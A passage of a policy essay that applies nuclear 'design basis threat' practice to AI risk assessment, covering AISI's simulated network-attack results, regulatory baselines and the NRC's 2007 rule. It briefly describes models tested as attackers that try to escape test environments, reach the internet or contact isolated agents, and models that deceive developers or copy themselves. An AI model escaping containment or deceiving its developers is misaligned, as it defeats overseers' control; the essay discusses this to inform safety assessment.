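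The laboratory gave no zone for collusion, in which several AI agents cooperate to commit fraud. It explained that one cannot assess this risk from a model's capability alone. The danger also depends on how many agents there are and whether they can communicate, which is a good reason to include the environment.

The three headings are easier to fill in than eight fields, but they also make it easier to leave out details. An assessor could write "criminal group" as the threat source without deciding whether the group has three members or three hundred. One advantage of the scheme is that a threat source need not be a person. Its seven risk areas include models that deceive their developers and models that copy themselves.

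### One result, field by field

The simulated network attack that Mythos Preview completed is a good test of the eight fields because AISI published more about its conditions than most assessors do. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database, which involves exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords and other credentials, and moving from one machine to another.

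Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It completed an average of 22 steps over all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The table lists what AISI disclosed about the assumed attacker.

| Field | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The model carried out the attack after explicit instructions to do so | The skill needed to set it up |
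| People | The model worked autonomously | How many people prepared the test |
| Money | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | The price |
| Time | 20 hours for a person; ten attempts | How long the model took |
| Access | AISI provided access to the network | Whether testers could fine-tune the model |
| Other tools and models | An agent with Kali Linux, a collection of hacking tools, when AISI first used the simulation | Whether the tools were the same for Mythos Preview |
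| Safeguards | – | Whether any were on |
| Target's defences | A small, vulnerable network with no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts | – |

The row for target defences is the only complete one, and it affects what the result means more than any other. It is why AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended company systems.

With only 10 attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 3 in 10 success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. GPT-5.5 later also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, but the two models' underlying success rates could still differ considerably.

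### Changing one field at a time

Suppose the network had defenders, and each of the 32 steps had a chance a of setting off an alert that ended the attack. If the alerts are independent and the model takes each step once, then

success rate = 0.3 × (1 − a)³²

A 2 per cent chance of an alert at each step cuts the success rate from 30 to about 16 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance cuts it to about 1 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. A model with information about the defenders might take steps less likely to set off alerts, while one that tried each step several times would set off more. But the figures show why nobody should apply the original 30 per cent to a company with a competent security team.

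The money field determines who can afford the attack. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that uses the full 100 million costs $1,000. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt needs 3.3 attempts on average, which cost about $3,300 and fit within the $10,000 that RAND allows a professional hacker working alone. At $50 per million tokens, the average cost rises to about $17,000, which is too much for the lone hacker but trivial for a criminal syndicate.

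If the attacker starts outside the network and has a one in five chance of breaking in, the overall success rate would be 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. But the attacker may not have to break in alone. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model built on progress that a different model had already made, which saved time and money. For a company that has only partly repaired the damage from an earlier attack, AISI's assumption that the attacker is already inside may be quite realistic.

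The RAND study concerns novices, as its title suggests. The AISI result is little evidence about them, because specialists built the simulation and set up the agent, and a beginner might fail before the attack began. AISI could test this by giving untrained people the same model and network and counting how many can start an attack.

Because the entry for safeguards is missing, readers can't tell which attackers the result covers. If the safeguards were on, permitted users could presumably do the same. If they were off, the result applies to someone who has stolen the weights, or to a trusted customer for whom Anthropic has relaxed the restrictions. In that case, it would also show what anyone could do once an equally capable open-weight model is released.

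### How many attackers to describe

No single attacker statement can cover a general-purpose model. With only three possible values for each of the eight fields, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. At ten attempts each, testers would have to run the simulation more than 65,000 times.

The credible-combination rule removes many of these, and nuclear authorities already work with several descriptions. The IAEA lets states write different DBTs for different facilities, and separate representative threat statements for theft, sabotage and assets that are likely targets of cyber-attacks. An AI assessor might begin with an ordinary customer, a criminal group that combines hosted and open-weight models, and a state that has stolen the weights. One set of tests can often cover more than one of these attackers. For example, the state and the criminal group could both start inside the network and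 differ only in how many attempts they can make.

The model itself should be a fourth attacker. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape their test environments, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The attacker's skill is whatever the model can do, and its access depends on the stage of development. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, then lets employees use them for practical work, and later offers them to customers. At each stage, it judges whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so an attacker statement from the first stage would be out of date by the third.

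Even four attacker descriptions leave gaps. For example, tests based on a lone beginner and a criminal syndicate don't cover a pair of competent students with a few thousand dollars. The assessor can estimate the students' chances of success from the results on either side, provided that more skill and money never make an attack less likely to succeed. That assumption is plausible for hacking, but the assessor should state it explicitly.

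### When precision misleads

A detailed statement can make a result look more reliable than it is. Someone who sees eight completed fields and a success rate may forget that the assessor chose the assumed attacker and that a real one may be different.

AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, is a good example. It is an attack on the kind of computers that control industrial equipment, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so it did not show what it could do with the industrial part. AISI therefore warned against concluding that industrial plants were safe from the model. An official could have drawn that conclusion from a precise record that the model failed with 100 million tokens and access to the network. A newer checkpoint has since completed the whole attack.

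A vague statement with only the word "failed" would have given the official even less reason to doubt the mistaken conclusion. The details at least let a specialist notice that the failure happened in the wrong place. The danger comes mostly from leaving out the unknowns, so a statement with several entries marked "unknown" is more useful than one where the assessor has filled every gap with a plausible guess.

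### What to keep secret

States keep a DBT secret because an attacker who learns that a site has prepared for six intruders can bring ten. Publishing a description of the attacker assumed in an AI assessment could also help real attackers. If a developer reveals that it tested its safeguards only against users who try for less than a day, a patient attacker will try for a week. A report that a successful attack costs about $3,300 might persuade a criminal that it is worth attempting. Some of the relevant knowledge about nuclear and radiological weapons is a state secret, and OpenAI's plans for that category mention the complexity of handling classified information.

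But secrecy does more harm in AI, because far more people have to act on the results. A few operators and guards can defend a reactor after reading a restricted document. The possible victims of a cyber-attack include every hospital, school and small company with a computer, and most of their staff will never have a security clearance. Attackers can also try prompts to find out much of what a developer might hide.

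A sensible division would be to publish the fields and approximate values, such as "a small criminal group with several months", and restrict access to the prompts that worked, the flaws the model exploited and the exact limits of the safeguards. Independent auditors could see the full version. Stelling and colleagues note that outside audits can hold a company to account even if it has made no firm public commitments, because auditors can check what it does.

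The AISI report already comes close to this. It says that the simulated network had no defenders, but does not explain how Mythos Preview got through the 32 steps. Criminals already knew that undefended networks are easy to attack, but a hospital manager can use this disclosure to decide whether to pay someone to monitor alerts.

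## Baselines set by a regulator

A developer that writes down its assumed attacker can still choose a weak one. Suppose three companies have equally capable models. With help from any of these models, 4 per cent of beginners, 12 per cent of biology graduates and 30 per cent of small professional teams complete a dangerous task. All three companies set the threshold at 10 per cent, but each assumes a different attacker. The company that assumes a beginner passes and the other two fail, though all three have reported their assumptions and results honestly.

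The state, rather than the operator, decides which attackers a nuclear site must defeat, and it accepts the main responsibility for stronger ones. Both parts of this arrangement could be useful for AI, but both have been hard to carry out in the United States, even for nuclear plants.

### Where the operator's responsibility ends

The IAEA tells states to set the dividing line because an operator may lack the resources to deal with the most capable attackers. The state has to weigh the cost and the effect on the plant's operation. The operator may still help against attackers above the line, for example by limiting the damage.

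Before it had any DBTs, the United States had already limited the attacks that nuclear plant owners must defend against. In 1967, amid fears that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida, the NRC's predecessor adopted a rule that is now 10 CFR 50.13. Under the rule, owners do not have to protect against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall, 2009) recounts how a federal court upheld the rule in 1968, accepting that reactors could not practicably withstand every modern weapon and that the whole nation shared the risk of an enemy attack.

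The 1967 rule seems to depend on who the attacker is, but terrorists can use some of the same weapons as an army. In 1994, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the bombing of the World Trade Center the year before, the NRC added vehicle bombs to its DBT. The industry argued that the rule excused it from defending against such bombs. The NRC disagreed, because a company can build a vehicle barrier but cannot reasonably be expected to shoot down missiles.

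By 2007, the NRC had stated this reasoning openly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final text of its revised rule, the DBT covers attackers against whom a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend. An attacker outside that range is beyond the design basis, whether or not anyone would call him an enemy of the state. In simplified form:

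operator's baseline = the lesser of (the credible threat, what private guards can reasonably defend against)

Attackers do not fall on a single scale, but the formula shows that the baseline depends on what private guards can handle as well as on the threat. This is not clear from the phrase "design basis threat". If the credible threat rises from 5 to 8 and private guards can handle at most 6, the baseline rises only from 5 to 6. Threats above 6 are left to someone else or go unaddressed.

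### The rule that Congress asked for

In 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise its DBTs and consider 12 factors, but it did not require the NRC to adopt any of them. The table shows how the NRC responded to each factor.

| Factor | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Added several groups of attackers and several points of entry |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyber-attacks; kept incapacitating agents |
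| Large, coordinated teams | Required defence against one group or several; kept the number of people secret |
| Help from several employees | Dropped the word "individual", so that there can be more than one insider |
| Suicide attacks | Added a willingness to "kill or be killed" |
| Threats from water and air | Added boats and boat bombs; left out aircraft |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Loosened the wording that limited the attackers' weapons |
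| Attackers who know the plant well | Added enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters |
| Long fires | Treated fire as a result of an attack; dealt with it in separate orders |
| Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Dealt with them in a separate order |
| Emergency planning | Dealt with it outside the DBT |
| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft |

Public comments influenced the rule. The NRC made cyber-attacks an explicit part of it after a commenter asked for an assessment of the computers at nuclear plants. About 820 of the 919 comments asked for barriers against aircraft, such as a "beamhenge" (a screen of steel beams and cables around a plant's important buildings), but the NRC rejected this request.

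The NRC replied that stopping an aircraft takes military weapons, which private guards do not have. It said other agencies would protect the airspace, and operators would prepare to limit the damage if a plane got through. It also reported that, according to its engineering studies of a few plants, a large aircraft was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

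Several commenters wanted operators to prepare for at least as many attackers as the 19 hijackers of 11 September. The NRC declined to commit to that number. It pointed out that one official report had counted the hijackings as four separate attacks, whereas the FBI had counted them as a single act by four teams. The average attacking force was about five people on the first count and 19 on the second.

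An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they could count as 700 attackers or as one attacker with 700 copies.

The NRC had also compared the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. It kept the resulting number secret, so the public cannot tell how that number compares with 19. The secrecy protects the plants, but outsiders have to trust that the NRC did not choose an attacker that is easy to defend against.

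### What the commissioners disagreed about

Four of the five commissioners approved the rule, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record of the vote, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007). The fifth, Gregory Jaczko, approved only part of it. He accepted leaving out aircraft that crash into a plant, but he wanted the rule to account for attackers who arrive by air and to make clear that it covered several vehicle bombs at once.

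Jaczko also complained that the NRC had no public criteria for choosing what to include in its description of the attackers, and that it had never adequately defined an "enemy of the state". He proposed a separate rule to set that threshold. Federal, state and local police could then train together at nuclear sites and defend them against any stronger attackers.

The majority thought that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable. It expected operators and government agencies to use whatever resources they had in any attack, and worried less about where one party's duty ended. This approach helps during an attack, when defenders should not delay to check whether the intruders outnumber those assumed in the DBT, but it is less helpful beforehand, when someone has to decide who will pay for which defences.

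Commissioner Edward McGaffigan argued that a plant could withstand attacks stronger than the DBT. The industry employed about 8,000 security officers at 64 sites, or 125 per site and 25 per shift, and they would fight from protected positions. To be confident of success, attackers would probably need to outnumber the defenders several to one. An operator that can defeat the described attackers with high assurance also has some chance against stronger ones.

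The same may be true of an AI developer's safeguards, since a classifier built to stop beginners may also slow down an expert. But McGaffigan could count guards and fences, whereas an expert may know how to phrase a request so that the classifier does not flag it. A regulator would need to test defences built for the baseline attacker before assuming that they weaken gradually against better ones.

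### The court case

Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the rule in court together with San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California, and the State of New York. They argued that basing the rule on what private guards could do left the public without adequate protection, and that the NRC should have included air attacks. A federal appeals court ruled against them in July 2009.

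Judge Hall, writing for the majority, compared an airliner to a missile because guards can fight people who drive through a fence, but no crew is left to fight after a plane hits a building. She also accepted that the NRC could rely on other agencies, because leaving a risk to someone else is different from ignoring it. All three judges agreed that the NRC could reasonably divide responsibility between operators and the government based on what private guards can do.

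Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on the issue of aircraft. He wrote that nobody disputed that terrorists might use them, and that the NRC's comforting conclusion contradicted every study in the case record. In one of those studies, Argonne National Laboratory warned that a crash might cause "serious damage if not total meltdown".

The judgment is limited evidence for the rule because the court considered only whether the NRC's decision was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether the agency had chosen the right attackers. Judges apply that test narrowly when an agency has technical expertise. The NRC did more about aircraft in 2009, when it required designers of new reactors to assess how well the reactors would withstand the impact of a large airliner, but it still classified such a crash as beyond the design basis.

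The case also shows that a government needs specific arrangements in place to accept responsibility for attacks beyond the design basis threat. The NRC could name the agencies that screen passengers and patrol the airspace. It had an agreement with the military to warn plants about diverted aircraft, and in March 2006 it rehearsed an attack with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the FBI. One of the three judges was still not persuaded. Without similar arrangements, an AI law that made governments responsible for the strongest attackers would only excuse developers from defending against them.

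### How long a regulator takes

The NRC issued its first emergency security orders in February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks. It strengthened the design basis threats by order in April 2003 and published the final rule in March 2007, five and a half years after the attacks.

Orders were faster than rulemaking because they did not require public comment, but this also left them open to challenge. Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace had sued over the earlier revision, arguing that the NRC had unlawfully changed the rule without the proper procedure. Public Citizen says the case became moot when the NRC agreed to hold a public rulemaking.

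Even the 19 months that the NRC took to strengthen its DBTs by order would be slow for AI. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than 16-fold in 19 months.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a partial solution. Its public rule gives only general attributes of the threat, such as the use of several groups, insiders and vehicle bombs. Specific details, such as weapons, are in restricted guidance documents, which the NRC can update without changing the rule as long as they stay within its scope. An AI regulator could similarly put "a small criminal group with access to several AI models" in a rule and list the models in guidance that it updates every few months.

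The more a regulator moves from the rule into guidance, the faster it can act, but the less the public can check. The NRC showed drafts of its guidance to the nuclear industry and to two states, New Jersey and Illinois, but not to the groups that criticised the rule. For AI, the names of the models an attacker is assumed to have would rarely need to be secret, so a regulator could publish that part of the guidance.

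### Different attackers for the same material

A single country can have several baselines. Kirkham and Kuperman compared the NRC with the Departments of Energy and Defense, which are also responsible for nuclear material. All three start from the same national intelligence estimates and follow similar procedures but set different requirements, so sites with identical or functionally equivalent material can have different levels of protection.

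The clearest example is research reactors, which the NRC exempts from the DBTs even where they hold highly enriched uranium. The exemption makes some sense for sabotage, because a small reactor can release far less radiation than a power station. Kirkham and Kuperman find it illogical for theft, because the consequences may be the same wherever terrorists obtain the material. The NRC responds that most research reactors have only limited quantities of the material, in forms that are hard to handle, and must follow other security rules.

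Thieves who know about such differences can target the less protected site. Kirkham and Kuperman recommend one DBT for every site that could contribute to catastrophic nuclear terrorism, with the government providing whatever security a private operator cannot afford. They argue that the government instead artificially lowers the threat that operators have to plan for, and in many cases does not provide the rest of the security needed.

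Their argument assumes that officials cannot reliably tell which sites terrorists value most or how the consequences of an attack would differ between sites. If they could, it would make sense to protect some sites more than others. AI regulators are at least as uncertain, so the argument applies to them too. If two models give the same help with the same weapon, there is little reason to assume a weaker attacker for one just because a different agency or company assesses it.

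### Who chooses the attacker for AI

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a baseline set by a regulator. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation, and to look for other risks.

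Under the Code, each developer should define a "security goal" that states which attackers the defences protecting its model are meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. This minimum is vague because it does not specify how many people, how much money or how much time the outsiders have. It covers both a lone hacker and a criminal syndicate, which RAND puts in different classes.

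The Code also lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. A signatory sets its own risk tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explains why staying below them is acceptable. Regulators can question the explanation, but they start from the company's choice.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is more specific about harms. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One way a model could contribute is by giving "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction. That suggests a user who is not already an expert, but the law does not describe the user further. Large developers must publish a framework with their own thresholds and explain how they apply it.

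| | The NRC's 2007 rule | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the harms | The NRC | The Code names four; the developer looks for others | The law |
| Who chooses the attacker | The NRC | The developer, above a general minimum | The developer |
| Who chooses the acceptable level | The NRC, which requires "high assurance" | The developer | The developer |
| When to review | Periodic threat reviews by the NRC | Framework at least yearly; reports on the most capable models at least every six months | Framework at least yearly |

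New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on developers to write their own safety frameworks. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot stop a company from assuming a weaker attacker.

These rules have some value as baselines. A company that has published its assumptions can face penalties if it ignores them, and outsiders can compare the attackers that different companies assume. But the three companies in the opening example could comply with such rules and still reach different verdicts on equally capable models.

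### A pledge that its author could withdraw

A baseline can change when the company that has to meet it also sets it. Anthropic, for example, had pledged to pause the development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, but it withdrew that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A respectable argument for withdrawing such a pledge is that if one developer pauses alone, its rivals may take the lead and release equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. The pause would then hurt the company badly and protect few people. Anthropic also published the change, so anyone could see that it had dropped the commitment.

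But a nuclear operator whose plant fell short of its DBT could not use the argument to continue as before, even if other plants also had too few guards. A common baseline also weakens the argument, because a company loses less by pausing if its rivals would have to pause under the same conditions. Competition is therefore a reason for a regulator to set the baseline, even if every developer sincerely wants a strict one.

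One withdrawn pledge does not show that companies always relax their own standards. Developers adopted thresholds before any law required them to, and a regulator might have chosen weaker ones. The advantage of an outside baseline is that a company cannot lower it when meeting it becomes expensive.

### Whether a regulator would know enough

The most serious practical objection is that AI regulators know less than the companies they regulate. The NRC has intelligence about terrorists that operators lack, and it has regulated the physical protection of nuclear plants for decades. In AI, much of the best information about attackers comes from developers' records of misuse, so officials who had to describe a realistic attacker would probably begin by asking the companies.

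A regulator can specify an attacker without knowing what a model can do, as long as it describes the skills and resources the attacker has before using the model. For example, it could require every developer to test biological risks with science graduates who have six months, a budget of $20,000 and no experience of making weapons. The developer would still run the tests and would know far more about the model than the regulator, but it could no longer report results only for beginners.

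Choosing that graduate as the baseline is partly a judgement about what society should tolerate, and a company has no special expertise in that. It is also a factual question, because a test with the wrong people can miss the danger. If most of the danger comes from small teams of professionals, a rule based on graduates would give false reassurance about every developer at once, whereas if companies chose their own baselines, one of them might choose correctly.

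A regulator can reduce this danger by setting a minimum. It could require tests against the graduate and let developers add other attackers they consider more important. The NRC's rule is similar, since operators must defeat the described attackers but may build stronger defences.

### How cost gets into a baseline

A regulator can also choose a weak attacker, especially if defending against a stronger one would be expensive. The IAEA openly allows states to assume a less capable attacker on cost-benefit grounds. American law is stricter, and the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, though it may for additional measures and for some details of how operators comply.

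Commenters on the 2007 rule suspected that the NRC had considered cost anyway, through the phrase about what private guards can "reasonably" do. The NRC denied this and referred to legal limits on weapons, and the court found no support for the accusation in the record. It also suggested that a much larger guard force might be impractical for other reasons, such as the facilities needed for a private "standing army".

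Practicality is hard to separate from cost, though. A site could house 500 guards if someone paid for the barracks. McGaffigan, who thought beamhenges would add almost no protection, also objected to their "exorbitant cost". An expensive defence can seem unreasonable even to people who are acting honestly.

An AI regulator would be under the same pressure. Suppose intelligence agencies believe that a foreign state's routine operations threaten a model's weights, but developers can afford to stop only criminal syndicates. If the regulator writes "criminal syndicates" into its rule and publishes nothing else, readers may conclude that no stronger attacker is likely. It could instead publish both the attacker it considers credible and the one developers have to stop. Readers would then see the difference, and legislators could decide whether to fund the extra protection.

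A baseline for model misuse can also be too strict, because a developer that has to assume very capable users may refuse many legitimate requests. A regulator therefore has good reason to consider the burden on the public, but it should do so after the tests, when it decides on safeguards. If it instead assumes a less capable attacker, the test results become less informative.

### Models from other countries

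A national regulator can penalise a company that does business in its territory, but it has little power over a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model, and none over copies that people have already downloaded. The NRC does not have this problem with power stations, because a reactor built abroad cannot be copied and used in the United States.

Attackers can also switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards, so a strict baseline for domestic developers might do little to reduce the harm. It could even increase the harm if customers switched to foreign models and domestic developers could no longer detect the misuse they detect now.

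This limits what the baseline can achieve but does not make it useless. The strongest models usually have no open-weight equivalent for some months, and safeguards can make a real difference in that time. Regulators also have authority over the potential victims in their own country. They could require hospitals and water companies to prepare for attackers who have the best open-weight model, wherever it came from, and this rule would not depend on the developer's cooperation.

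### A less detailed description

For most of these purposes, a representative threat statement would suit AI better than a DBT. A regulator could describe a few types of attacker once and use those descriptions in rules for every developer, instead of tailoring one to each model or company. According to the IAEA, the process of preparing such a statement is typically less rigorous at each step than for a DBT and may involve fewer organisations, so a regulator could probably revise it faster.

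The NRC rejected a request for a separate design basis threat for each plant because it wanted the same one to apply to all comparable facilities. Operators account for differences between sites in their security plans. AI developers could similarly assume the same attackers but use different safeguards, depending on whether they host a model or release its weights.

Nuclear regulators do not show their threat statement to operators, but AI regulators should show theirs to developers and let them challenge it, because developers may notice that it is out of date before the regulator does.

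The IAEA advises states to consider a full DBT even for less dangerous material if the threat assessment is too uncertain, or if there is a highly capable group whose intentions are unknown. Both conditions fit AI rather well, which is an argument for using a full DBT. But the extra assurance of a DBT comes from fitting a site's defences to particular attackers and testing whether they hold, which requires a site. A regulator could do this for the weights of the most dangerous models.

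For public use of the model, the less detailed statement offers less assurance and is easier to justify. The regulator could require every developer to test a model with the same three or four attackers, so that officials could compare the results. A developer that met the requirement would have shown how much the model helped those attackers with the tested tasks, but not that the model was safe in general.
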